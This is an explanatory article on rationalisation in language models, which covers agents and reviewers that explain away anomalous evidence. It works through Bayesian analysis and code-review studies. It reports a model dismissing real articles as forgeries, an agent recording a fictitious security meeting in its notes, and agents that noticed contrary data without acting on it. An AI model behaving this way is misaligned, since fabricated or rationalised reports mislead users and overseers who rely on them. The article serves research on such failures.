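# Rationalisation in language models: when one input is used to explain away anomalies in another

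## What does it mean for a model to explain away one input with another?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text. People use these models to review code, read medical scans, analyse data and carry out long tasks with software tools, and in most of this work the model receives several kinds of evidence at once. A model rationalises when it settles on one explanation for all the evidence and discounts whatever conflicts with that explanation more heavily than the support for it warrants.

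In code review, for example, a programmer might submit a change that deletes the check on whether a user may open a file, and write in the description that the check has moved to another module. The deletion looks dangerous, but the description, if true, makes it harmless. It may well be true, since programmers often move checks, and a model that treated every deleted line as a security hole would be useless as a reviewer. But descriptions don't always match the code. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025) tests whether models can spot descriptions that omit, exaggerate or misrepresent part of a change. Here, the reviewer can open the other module to see whether the check is there.

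The code and the description are two input streams. An input stream is one distinguishable source of information given to a model, such as an image, a caption, a tool result or the model's own earlier reasoning. The deletion is an anomaly, meaning something in one stream that would count against the conclusion the other streams suggest. In a joint reading, the model gets the code and the description in one context and returns one verdict. In a separate reading, one copy of the model judges the code without seeing the description, another judges the description, and the judgements are combined afterwards. A drawback of separate reading is that a model that sees only the code will flag every harmless relocation. Separate reading also doesn't make anomalies easy to spot. *InquiTree* (2026) planted plausible but false results in a simulated research project, and many models identified the fakes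 at about chance when they saw them out of context, though working inside the full project could lower performance further.

Explaining away is a valid inference in which learning of one cause of an effect makes another cause less likely. For example, if a check is missing from code, the programmer may have moved it or dropped it by mistake, and a reviewer who finds it in a new place has good reason to think a mistake less likely. How far the reviewer should discount a mistake depends on how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Rationalisation is discounting it further than the evidence allows. The same words can express either one. "The check now runs in the other module, so this deletion removes a duplicate" is a sound finding if the reviewer opened the module and saw the check, but if the reviewer did not look, it repeats the programmer's claim as though the code had confirmed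 it.

### Unnoticed, overridden or reinterpreted

Suppose the other module contains no such check and the model approves the change anyway. The approval alone doesn't show which of three things happened. The model may not have noticed the deletion, in which case its review describes a routine tidy-up. It may have noticed the anomaly and overridden it, in which case its review says the permission check is gone but doesn't explain why that is harmless. Or it may have reinterpreted the deletion as part of moving the check to the other module, which is the only one of the three that is rationalisation in the strict sense.

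A single experiment produced all of these outcomes. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents (models that plan, run code and act over many steps) biology questions with datasets, then altered the data so that they no longer supported the expected answer. When the altered data pointed to a different answer, in most of the runs that kept the old one the agent never mentioned a conflict. In another condition, the researchers deleted PECAM1, the gene that was the expected answer. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the gene was missing from the dataset and chose it anyway, as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". It is a mild case, because the question forced a choice and the other options were well-known markers of other cell types, but the agent still failed to state plainly that the question could not be answered from the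 data.

When researchers swapped two genes in a dataset, some agents wrote that the labels looked wrong and kept the textbook answer. They reinterpreted contrary evidence as a labelling error. They were right about the labels, but correctly diagnosing a problem with the data does not settle what the data support. The agents based their explanation on what they had learned in training rather than on another input, but training knowledge can be used to explain away evidence in the same way.

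A purer example comes from vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) describes a picture of a folded newspaper paired with a question that presupposes a magazine. In its chain of thought, the model stops checking whether there is a magazine, takes the newspaper to be the magazine, and goes on to locate it. It uses the newspaper, the one object that should have counted against the question's premise, as evidence for that premise.

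*Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) studies a behaviour close to overriding, in which an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then acts without resolving it. One agent had to reconstruct a causal network under the rule that nothing causes node U. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the rule, then reversed the arrows without asking what in the data had produced them. The paper's definition counts an explicit argument for one side as a resolution, so a model that used a bad argument to dismiss an anomaly could go unlabelled. Counts of strained coherence therefore can't be used as counts of rationalisation.

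A model that never mentions something in its transcript may still have noticed it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, classify contrary evidence in failed agent runs as used, acknowledged without action, present in an agent's input but never mentioned, or never seen by any agent. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found no remark that anything might be wrong in 27 of 30 failing runs, so silence seems to be common.

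Noticing an oddity and inventing a reason for it are separate events, and *Unpredictable But Expected* (Liu, Oh and Demberg, 2026) codes them separately. The study gave reasoning models short passages in which someone does something odd, such as digging a hole with a fork. The context makes the oddity appropriate, for instance by introducing Mary as a surprising person, so the correct reading accepts the fork. A language model acting as judge then labelled 760 summaries of the models' reasoning. Some went beyond the context to make the odd detail fit, suggesting for example that a child or someone short of tools might use a fork. When the context called Mary surprising, 46% of summaries contained such an invention. When Mary was recounting a dream, 55% did, but 57% concluded that the odd detail did not fit, so a model can evidently invent an explanation without accepting it.

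*Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) tested how well 13 models could write explanations that make two apparently contradictory statements compatible. An explanation succeeds if a judge model finds that, with the explanation added, the second statement follows from the first. A false explanation can succeed because the test measures only whether it fits the statements.

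Researchers also use "rationalisation" to mean reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before the chain of thought began, and that pushing the activity along the same direction changed the answer. This kind of rationalisation can happen with a single input and no anomaly. It may occur when a model uses one input to discount another, but neither implies the other.

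Many studies cannot draw any of these distinctions because they record only the final answer. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) points out that tests of automated code review commonly score whether a system correctly classified the code as vulnerable or benign. A model that rejects a bad change because of an irrelevant detail can still get full marks. The paper's remedy is to separately score the verdict, the identification of the actual flaw, and the supporting evidence from the code.

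### Two episodes

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. The model would not accept that the year was 2025. In Karpathy's account, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he kept supplying articles and images, and the model kept finding reasons why they were fake. It accused him of using generative AI, listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and cited tiny details in image-search thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy then realised that he had left the search tool off. When he turned it on, the model ran its own searches and accepted the year.

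The episode shows how a model can use one story to dismiss any number of anomalies, as it treated each new article as another forgery. Some of its doubt was reasonable, since a model without search cannot independently check the date and people do send it fabricated pictures. Karpathy also suspected that the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) was out of date. If he was right, part of the false story may have come from that prompt rather than from training. The evidence is one person's recollection of one conversation, with no comparison run, so it does not show how often this happens or why search convinced the model when the articles had not.

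Later reports suggest that it was not a one-off, and that the answer may give no sign of it. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026, a user asks Gemini 3 who leads the US Department of War and gets a reply naming Pete Hegseth, which anyone scoring the answer would have marked correct. But in its reasoning, the model had concluded that the news snippets behind that reply suggested "alternate reality or satire".

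The other episode comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. On 31 March 2025 the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. The agent tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team, and its notes then recorded a meeting with that team that never took place. According to the notes, the agent learned at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It gave staff this explanation and stopped claiming to be a person.

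The anomaly was the agent's own record of claiming to be human, and the April Fool's story that explained it combined a true input, the date, with an invented one, a meeting. The story still led the agent back to the right conclusion. Any harm would come from the agent's notes, which it kept to consult later, because a fictitious meeting recorded there is a false input to everything that follows. Anthropic wrote that it did not know what had set off the episode or how the agent recovered, and declined to generalise from one example. The April Fool's story may have caused the recovery or merely accompanied it.

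### Holding one input fixed

To measure this effect, researchers keep one input fixed, vary another and compare the model's answers with those it gives from a single input. In the code case, they would show a model the same change with an honest description, with a misleading one and with none. The usual summary is the flip rate, the share of correct single-input judgements that change when a second input is added. If a model judges 80 changes correctly from the code alone and a misleading description alters 12 of those judgements, the flip rate is 15%. But a model's answers also vary from run to run. If simply repeating the test alters 4 of the 80 judgements, or 5%, only about 10 of the 15 percentage points can be attributed to the description.

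Zhang and Li ran a thorough version on 18 questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity cell by cell. They kept each question and its background fixed and varied the data: original, harmlessly shuffled, with the decisive evidence removed, and with that evidence reversed to support another option. A statistic chosen in advance confirmed that each edit worked as intended. They also tested the questions with no data. The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with none, so most of their accuracy did not depend on the data. Shuffling changed answers no more often than a simple rerun did. When the evidence was reversed, 61% of runs chose the option it now supported and 30% kept the original answer.

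Those figures alone don't show whether the agents were stubborn or just poor at analysis. So the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, which preserved the evidence but kept the agents from using most of what they already knew. The share of runs following reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, and their prior knowledge had been interfering, although the codes also removed other verbal cues.

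Zhang and Li give a short proof that studying a single run, however closely, could not have revealed this. For any record of an agent reaching an answer from some data, one can construct two agents that produce exactly that record and differ only in whether they would follow the new evidence or repeat the same answer if the data changed. Any score that depends only on the original run must be the same for both agents.

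*MC-CXR* (2026) pairs each of its 240 chest X-ray cases with misleading contexts that all imply the same wrong label. A model that switches to that label has probably followed the context, while a switch to a different wrong answer looks more like confusion. For one of the ten models tested, the share of these errors that matched the implied label ranged from 0 to 86%, depending on the kind of context.

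A model's own reasoning is harder to vary, because the model writes it. Experimenters can vary it with a prefill, which is text they place at the start of the model's output for the model to continue. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, prefill one false statement about an image and compare the result with that of a content-free prefill, so that the presence of inserted text alone cannot explain the difference.

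None of these comparisons distinguishes overriding from reinterpretation. Telling them apart requires reading the model's reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the answer. With thousands of transcripts, an LLM judge usually does this, and it is also doing a joint reading. Zhang and Li gave judges the agent's transcript and the benchmark's original answer without telling them that the data might have changed. A Claude judge scored runs that followed the reversed evidence higher than runs that ignored it only about 12% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the reference answer was not enough.

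## When is one piece of evidence a good reason to discount another?

If a code change deletes a permission check and its description says the check has moved to another module, the reviewer has some reason to discount the deletion. How much depends on how often programmers write that description for harmful changes compared with harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, uses those two frequencies to calculate how much to discount the anomaly, and so gives a standard for when a reader has discounted it too far.

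The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a claim with a probability of 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a hypothesis H and two input streams, A and B, the rule is:

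odds of H given A and B = prior odds of H × [P(A | H) ÷ P(A | not H)] × [P(B | A, H) ÷ P(B | A, not H)]

The vertical bar means "given", and the prior odds are the odds before either stream is seen. The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of A. The second is the likelihood ratio of B, calculated only among cases where A has occurred. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds), the multiplications become additions.

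### The deleted check in numbers

Suppose that 10% of changes to a project are harmful, and that 40% of harmful changes delete a permission check, compared with 5% of harmless ones. The deletion then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds that a change is harmful from 1:9 to 8:9. A reviewer who knows only about the deletion should therefore put the probability of harm at about 47%, up from 10%.

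Next the reviewer reads the author's description. Suppose that 70% of harmless deletions come with a note that the check has moved, and that 50% of harmful deletions do too, because a programmer who has lost a check by mistake often believes it still exists somewhere else. The second likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.7, or about 0.71, and the probability of harm falls from 0.47 to about 0.39. The description helps only a little because harmful deletions come with this note nearly as often as harmless ones.

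An independent test could replace the description. Someone other than the author would try to open a forbidden file and confirm that the new module blocks the attempt. If this happens for 70% of harmless deletions and only 5% of harmful ones, the ratio is now about 0.07, and the probability of harm falls to about 0.06. Counting the cases in a batch of 2,000 changes gives the same results.

| What the reviewer knows | Harmful changes that fit | Harmless changes that fit | Probability of harm |
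|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 1,800 | 0.10 |
| A check is gone | 80 | 90 | 0.47 |
| A check is gone and the author writes that it moved | 40 | 63 | 0.39 |
| A check is gone and an independent test confirms the move | 4 | 63 | 0.06 |

A rationalising reader has only the author's description but treats it as though it were the independent test. This reader puts the probability of harm at 6% when the evidence supports 39%, which makes the odds too low by a factor of ten. The reader was right to discount the deletion but discounted it too much. The description would cancel the deletion completely, bringing the probability back to 10%, only if its likelihood ratio were one-eighth. People who make harmful deletions would then have to write such a description less than 9% of the time.

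A real reviewer wouldn't be given these figures, but a team could estimate them from its past changes. Sensible people might still disagree about whether the 50% should be 40% or 60%, but that would change the answer by only a few percentage points. To get an answer as low as 6%, a reader would have to believe that people who lose a check by mistake almost never think they have moved it.

An experimenter who wants to detect rationalisation has to measure how much the description shifts the reader's odds, because the final verdict also depends on the prior. In a project where only one change in a hundred is harmful, the deletion and the description together give a probability of harm of about 5%, and a reviewer who approves the change may be acting sensibly. If half of all changes are harmful, the same evidence gives 85%. The description multiplies the odds of harm by 0.71 in both projects.

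### Evidence that overlaps

The second likelihood ratio has to take the first stream into account because two streams, A and B, often carry some of the same information. A reader can work out each ratio separately and multiply them only if the streams are conditionally independent given the hypothesis, H. This means that learning A would not change the probability of B for someone who already knew whether H was true. In symbols, P(B | A, H) = P(B | H), and the same holds for not H.

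The deletion and the description fail this condition, because a programmer will normally write that a check has moved only when a check is gone from its old place. In the batch of 2,000 changes, the description accompanies 40 of the 200 harmful changes, or 20%, and 63 of the 1,800 harmless ones, or 3.5%. Someone who saw only the description should therefore raise the odds of harm by a factor of about 5.7, because the description shows that a check has been touched. Multiplying that 5.7 by the deletion's 8 counts the deletion twice and gives a probability of harm of 84%, when the right answer is 39%. Any rule for merging separate scores has to deal with this overlap.

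Overlap can also make a lot of evidence weaker than it looks. When Gemini 3 kept denying that the year was 2025, Andrej Karpathy showed it one article after another. Suppose a model in 2024 would have a 5% chance of meeting a user who forges articles from the future, and a user in 2025 could certainly produce a real one. The first article then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of 2025. But someone who has forged one article would probably forge nine more, so all ten together still have a ratio of about 20. Ten articles from unconnected sources, each with a ratio of 20, would have a combined ratio of about ten trillion.

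The model's own searches came through a channel that the user did not control. That would be a good reason for the model to use search results to settle a question that the articles could not, although nothing in Karpathy's account shows that it reasoned this way. It still would not justify treating the articles as worthless, because a ratio of 20 is substantial evidence.

### Two causes of one alarm

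Explaining away arises when two separate causes can produce the same effect. A standard example is a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Suppose burglaries and earthquakes are independent, and each has a 1% chance of happening on a given night. Either one always triggers the alarm, and nothing else does. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises from 1% to about 50%. If the owner then learns that there was an earthquake, it drops back to 1%, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm with or without a burglar. The alarm is therefore no longer evidence of a burglary.

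The probability of a burglary falls back to 1%, not to zero, because earthquakes don't prevent burglaries. When two causes arise independently and each can only make the effect more likely, learning that one occurred can lower the probability of the other to its prior, but no further. But in the code example, the independent test lowered the probability of harm from its starting point of 10% to 6%, because besides supplying another reason for the deletion, it gave direct evidence that the system still refuses forbidden requests.

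The discount also depends on how reliably the rival cause produces the effect. Suppose that earthquakes trigger this alarm only one time in five. A burglary is then about 83% likely when the alarm sounds, and about 5% likely once the owner learns of an earthquake. That is still five times the prior, because an earthquake alone usually doesn't trigger the alarm. Someone who attributes the alarm entirely to the earthquake therefore underestimates the chance of a burglary.

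### Language models on puzzles with two causes

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, tested whether language models explain away at all. They used puzzles from Rehder and Waldmann's study of people, *Failures of explaining away and screening off*. Each puzzle describes two independent causes of one effect. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socio-economic mobility. The reader learns the state of some of the three variables and rates, from 0 to 100, how likely another is to be present. The 11 questions cover reasoning from causes to effect and from effect to causes. The three cover stories are about society, the economy and the weather. Rehder and Waldmann chose subjects that their students were unlikely to know much about, and varied which state of each variable was the causal one.

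This first study compared four models with 48 undergraduates at New York University. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. The other two models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, wrongly judged that when the effect was present, the presence of one cause made the other more likely.

In *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) extended the test to more than 20 models. They replaced the variable names with random strings to see whether the models relied on what they already knew about the topics. They also added irrelevant text to some prompts, and asked for answers both with and without a chain of thought. To measure explaining away, they took the probability assigned to one cause when the effect is present and the other cause is absent, then subtracted the probability assigned to it when the effect and the other cause are both present.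 A higher score means stronger explaining away.

Most models scored higher than the students. *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (Dettki, 2025), a master's thesis on the same puzzles, reports a student score of 0.099, or about ten points on the 100-point scale. It ranks 29 model configurations, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and 24 scored above the students. The five that scored lower are all small or old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. Writing a chain of thought sharply raised the scores of several weak models, and every configuration explained away to some degree when it wrote one.

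The reported human baseline differs between these publications, although all of them use the same 48 students. One reason is that the thesis defines explaining away in two ways. The formula in its text starts from the case where the reader doesn't know whether the other cause is present, while the chart that gives 0.099 starts from the case where the reader knows it is absent. For the alarm that either cause always triggers, the formula gives 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49 and the chart's version gives 1.00 − 0.01 = 0.99. The first study also fitted the students' answers with a different mathematical model from the later work, so its estimates of how strong the students thought the causes were are on a different scale.

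Some of the gap between people and models may come from how they gave their answers. The students moved a slider that started at 50, while the models wrote a number. Dettki and colleagues suggest that the slider may have drawn the students' answers towards the middle, which would shrink the differences between those answers.

The puzzles can't show whether a higher score means better reasoning, because they don't specify how common the causes are or how reliably they work, so they have no single correct answer. In the later work, Dettki's team described each reader with a formula called a leaky noisy-OR. It has a background rate b, the chance that the effect happens when neither stated cause is present, and a strength m for each cause. With both causes present, the probability of the effect is 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂). If a cause is absent, its factor drops out.

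Two consistent readers can get very different scores under this formula, even if both think each cause is present half the time. One assumes that each cause always produces the effect and that nothing else does, so b is 0 and m is 1. This reader gives the first cause a probability of 1 when the second is absent and 0.50 when it is present, for a score of 0.50. The other thinks the effect happens 20% of the time without either cause and that each cause produces it 70% of the time. This reader's probabilities are 0.79 and 0.55, for a score of 0.24.

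Most models resemble the first reader more than the students do. In the thesis, the fitted strength minus the fitted background rate is about 0.45 for the students and close to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. People evidently give more weight to causes that nobody has mentioned. The prompts don't specify whether readers should do so, and earlier research found that people explain away less than they should, so the models' higher scores don't in themselves show error. But Dettki and colleagues warn that such rule-like reasoning may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable. A code reviewer who reasons this way might treat the causes named in a description as the only ones possible.

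The puzzles also leave out the step where rationalisation usually begins. They present the rival cause as an observed fact, whereas a code description is only a claim that the check has moved. In the earlier example, where either cause always triggers the alarm, suppose the owner hears about the earthquake from a neighbour. When the alarm sounds, this neighbour reports an earthquake 70% of the time if there was one and 50% of the time if there wasn't. After the report, the probability of a burglary should be about 42%, but an owner who takes the report as fact will put it at 1%. This owner could still answer all 11 puzzles correctly, because the mistake is accepting the earthquake too readily, and the puzzles don't test that.

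The puzzles name every variable and state that the causes work independently, but someone reading a long code change must also notice the deletion and think of what might have caused it. So the results make it unlikely that an inability to do the basic inference is why capable models rationalise, but they don't show how well models judge a doubtful explanation. The newest models in the thesis date from August 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

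### When the conclusion changes the evidence

Bayes' rule reasons from the evidence to the conclusion. *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (Holyoak and Simon, 1999) proposes that in people, an emerging conclusion also changes how they rate the evidence. Psychologists model this as a network in which every claim, including the conclusion, has a level of acceptance. Claims that fit together raise one another's levels and claims that conflict lower them, and the adjustments repeat until the network settles. By then one group of claims has high acceptance and the claims that conflict with it have low acceptance, even if the two groups began nearly equal.

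Holyoak and Simon tested this with 54 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students first rated separate statements from −5 to 5, such as whether the Internet resembles a newspaper and whether it resembles a telephone system. They then judged an invented lawsuit in which Quest, a bankrupt software company, sued an investor named Smith for libel over a message he had posted online. The case depended on six disputed points that matched the earlier statements, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith was being vindictive, and whether the law should treat the Internet like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or like a telephone system, which cannot. After giving a verdict, the students rated the points again.

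The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. On a combined scale where positive numbers favour Quest, the two groups started close together, at 0.37 and −0.20, and ended at 1.42 and −1.56. All six points moved towards the verdict. Before the case, only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict were significantly positive, and afterwards 20 were. Three-quarters of the students rated their confidence in the verdict at 4 or 5 out of 5, although the group had split almost evenly.

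The students' ratings shifted before they gave a final verdict. Holyoak and Simon told some of them to delay their verdict because another judge's ruling in a related case would soon give them important information, and collected an extra set of ratings while they waited. These had already shifted about as far as the final ones. The students had just said which way they were leaning, so they were not entirely uncommitted, but 6 of the 30 in this condition later changed sides, which suggests that the leaning was not yet a decision. The main analysis excludes those six. For the other 24, the shift can't simply have been an attempt to justify a verdict they had already given.

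Some of this movement could be legitimate. If Smith's message was baseless, a vindictive motive becomes more likely, so a Bayesian reader would let one point affect the other. It is harder to justify letting Smith's motive or the cause of Quest's collapse affect whether the Internet is like a newspaper, yet the newspaper and telephone ratings moved too. Both groups initially favoured both comparisons mildly, and the two ratings had a weak positive correlation of 0.28. By the end the correlation was −0.65, which suggests that people had come to treat the two comparisons as incompatible.

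Both groups had read the same case, so the facts alone cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. At the start, they differed on one statement, that the law ought to regulate communication over the Internet, which future Quest supporters rated 1.96 on average and future Smith supporters −1.09. Holyoak and Simon suggest that this difference may have started the later shifts, at least for some students. A Bayesian could let such a difference affect the verdict, but not the rating of every other point.

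Simon and colleagues (2004) describe another test from the same research, in which the experimenters varied the information about one point. More people decided for the side that the information favoured. Ratings of all the other points also shifted, including those with little or no connection to the point that was varied.

This gives a second way for a code reviewer to go wrong, besides overrating the description as if it were an independent test. A coherence-driven reviewer might give the description its proper ratio of 0.71, start to lean towards "harmless", and then decide that the deletion was never very suspicious. If the reviewer lowers the deletion's ratio from 8 to 2, the probability of harm comes out at about 0.14 instead of 0.39. The description has then counted twice, once as evidence itself and once by weakening the evidence from the deletion.

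An experimenter who wants to detect rationalisation has to choose the question carefully. A reviewer who has read in the description that a check is gone learns nothing new from seeing the deletion in the code, and would be correct to call it uninformative. Bayes' rule gives the same final odds whichever is read first, but the order changes how much each one shifts the odds. A better question is how much more often harmful changes delete checks than harmless ones do. One author's reassuring note should barely affect the answer, so if the reviewer's estimate falls from 8 times to 2 times after reading it, the reviewer's conclusion about this change has altered their assessment of the evidence.

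## Does a description change what a model finds in unchanged material?

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wording alone changes what a model finds in code. The test used 497 files from open-source projects, of which 247 contained a known security flaw and 250 had contained one that programmers had since fixed. The typical file was about 700 lines long and most fixes changed five lines or fewer, so a flawed file and its fixed version look almost the same.

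Six models judged the files under five framings. One framing was neutral. One suggested that the file might contain a flaw, and another asserted that it contained a specific type of flaw. The weak reassuring framing suggested that the code was secure, and the strong one asserted that a specific type of flaw was absent. Four of the models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, were already old when the study appeared. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

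| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, strong reassurance | Fixed files flagged, strong reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
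| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

Strong reassurance cut the share of flawed files that GPT-4o-mini flagged from 97.2% to 3.6%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, which is not a statistically significant change. Weak reassurance changed the rate by less than two percentage points for four of the models, but lowered it to 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 15% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Wording that pointed towards a flaw had little effect on most models, because they already flagged nearly everything. Haiku's rate started lower. Oddly, it fell to 44% when the prompt suggested that there might be a flaw, but rose to 83% when the prompt asserted one.

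### A shifted threshold or a lost ability

GPT-4o-mini could hardly tell flawed files from fixed ones under either wording. Under neutral wording it flagged almost every file, including 96.8% of the fixed ones, and when the wording changed it flagged almost none. Its lower detection rate on flawed files is therefore weak evidence that it lost an ability to find flaws.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements like these, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that a judge raises a flag whenever the evidence in a case exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the evidence separates flawed cases from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

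d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of flawed files that the model flags, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of fixed files that it flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. A model that cannot tell flawed files from fixed ones has a d′ of 0, however many files it flags. Laubrock explains in *Represented but misread* (2026) that a general bias towards one answer shifts the criterion equally for all cases and does not change how the cases rank by strength of evidence.

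For GPT-4o-mini, strong reassurance moved the criterion far, from about −1.9 to +1.9. Sensitivity stayed close to zero and, if anything, rose, from about 0.05 to 0.26. The false-alarm rates are somewhat too high, because a fixed file can contain other flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 flags on fixed files and found that a quarter pointed to a real problem that the fix had not addressed.

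In all six models, the gap between flawed and fixed files was wider under strong reassurance than under neutral wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it grew from about 2 percentage points to 21. The researchers also compared the explanation for every flag on a flawed file with the actual fix. Under neutral wording, the model identified the right flaw in between 29% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 54% (Claude Opus 4.5) of these explanations. Under strong reassurance, that share rose to 61.5% for Opus 4.5, and from 42% to 58.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

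Multiplying these shares by the flag rates gives the proportion of flawed files in which each model named the real flaw. For Opus 4.5, this is about 52% under neutral wording and 55% under strong reassurance. For Sonnet 4.5, it is about 41% and 44%. Sonnet 4.5's flag rate on flawed files fell by 22 percentage points, but it named the real flaw about as often, so most of the flags it dropped must have been about something else.

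The strong reassurance may have helped in one respect, because denying a specific type of flaw also names the type to look for, which the neutral prompt did not do. Reassurance can still make older models miss flaws. GPT-4o-mini named the right flaw in eight of its nine remaining flags, but it missed the other 239.

A changed verdict on these files therefore may not be rationalisation. A model that flags a file for the wrong reason, then approves it when its description is reassuring, may never have detected the real flaw.

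### Reputation, task wording and earlier verdicts

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) varied the kinds of context that a code reviewer normally receives. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 435 flawed pieces of C and C++ code and the fixed version of each. They also used about 2,200 flawed pieces of Java and Python, which had no fixed versions. Each kind of context came in a reassuring and an alarming form, with two wordings of each.

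For author reputation, one prompt attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, and the other to a newly hired junior developer. For task framing, a reassuring prompt said that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays, while an alarming one warned that missing a flaw could lead to a security breach. For the earlier verdict, the prompt said that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or as vulnerable.

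The average effects were 18.4% for reputation, 33.2% for task framing and 23.5% for an earlier verdict. These figures are relative: Shahriar and colleagues took the difference between the shares of flawed code that a model flagged under the alarming and reassuring forms, then divided it by the share flagged under neutral wording. A model that flags 70% under the alarming form, 50% under the reassuring form and 60% under neutral wording would have an effect of 33%, although the difference is only 20 percentage points.

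The averages also don't show the direction of the changes. GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of flawed C and C++ code when told the author was a security expert, 90% under neutral wording, and 81% when told an earlier analysis had marked the code as vulnerable. A model that simply accepted what the context implied would have flagged less of the expert's code than under neutral wording, and more of the code already marked as vulnerable.

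Some of the smaller effects may be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12 flawed pieces of code only when the author was described as junior and 15 others only when the author was described as an expert. Shahriar and colleagues interpret this as two opposing effects that cancel out, but running the same prompt twice could produce a similar pattern. Even changes of wording that carry no information can matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two equivalent judging prompts produced different majority verdicts on several of the ten questions tested. The larger effects in Shahriar and colleagues' code study are more reliable. When the researchers repeated the experiment three times on a smaller sample, 37 of 42 differences remained clearly distinguishable from zero, and the five exceptions all came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

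The main finding is that, across 48 combinations of model, context and wording, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of flawed code flagged came with a rise of about 10 points for fixed code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% of flawed code and 63% of fixed code under neutral wording. When the prompt reported that an earlier analysis had found the code vulnerable, it flagged 89% and 84%. The researchers compare the context to a volume knob because it changes how willing a model is to flag code without making it better at finding flaws.

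This is good evidence that context moves the threshold, but weaker evidence that it leaves ability intact, because most of the models could barely tell flawed code from fixed code even under neutral wording. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91.3% of flawed code and 90.8% of fixed code. Gemini 2.5 Pro separated the two best, with a gap of only about 12 percentage points. A description might well impair a much more accurate reviewer, and this experiment could not have detected that.

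A shifted threshold would mostly change verdicts on borderline cases, and the results fit that. Author reputation had an average effect of 17 percentage points on types of flaw that a reviewer can find only by reasoning through the program, such as a division by zero. The average was about 9 points for types with a recognisable pattern in the code, such as freeing the same memory twice.

### Judges shown an earlier score

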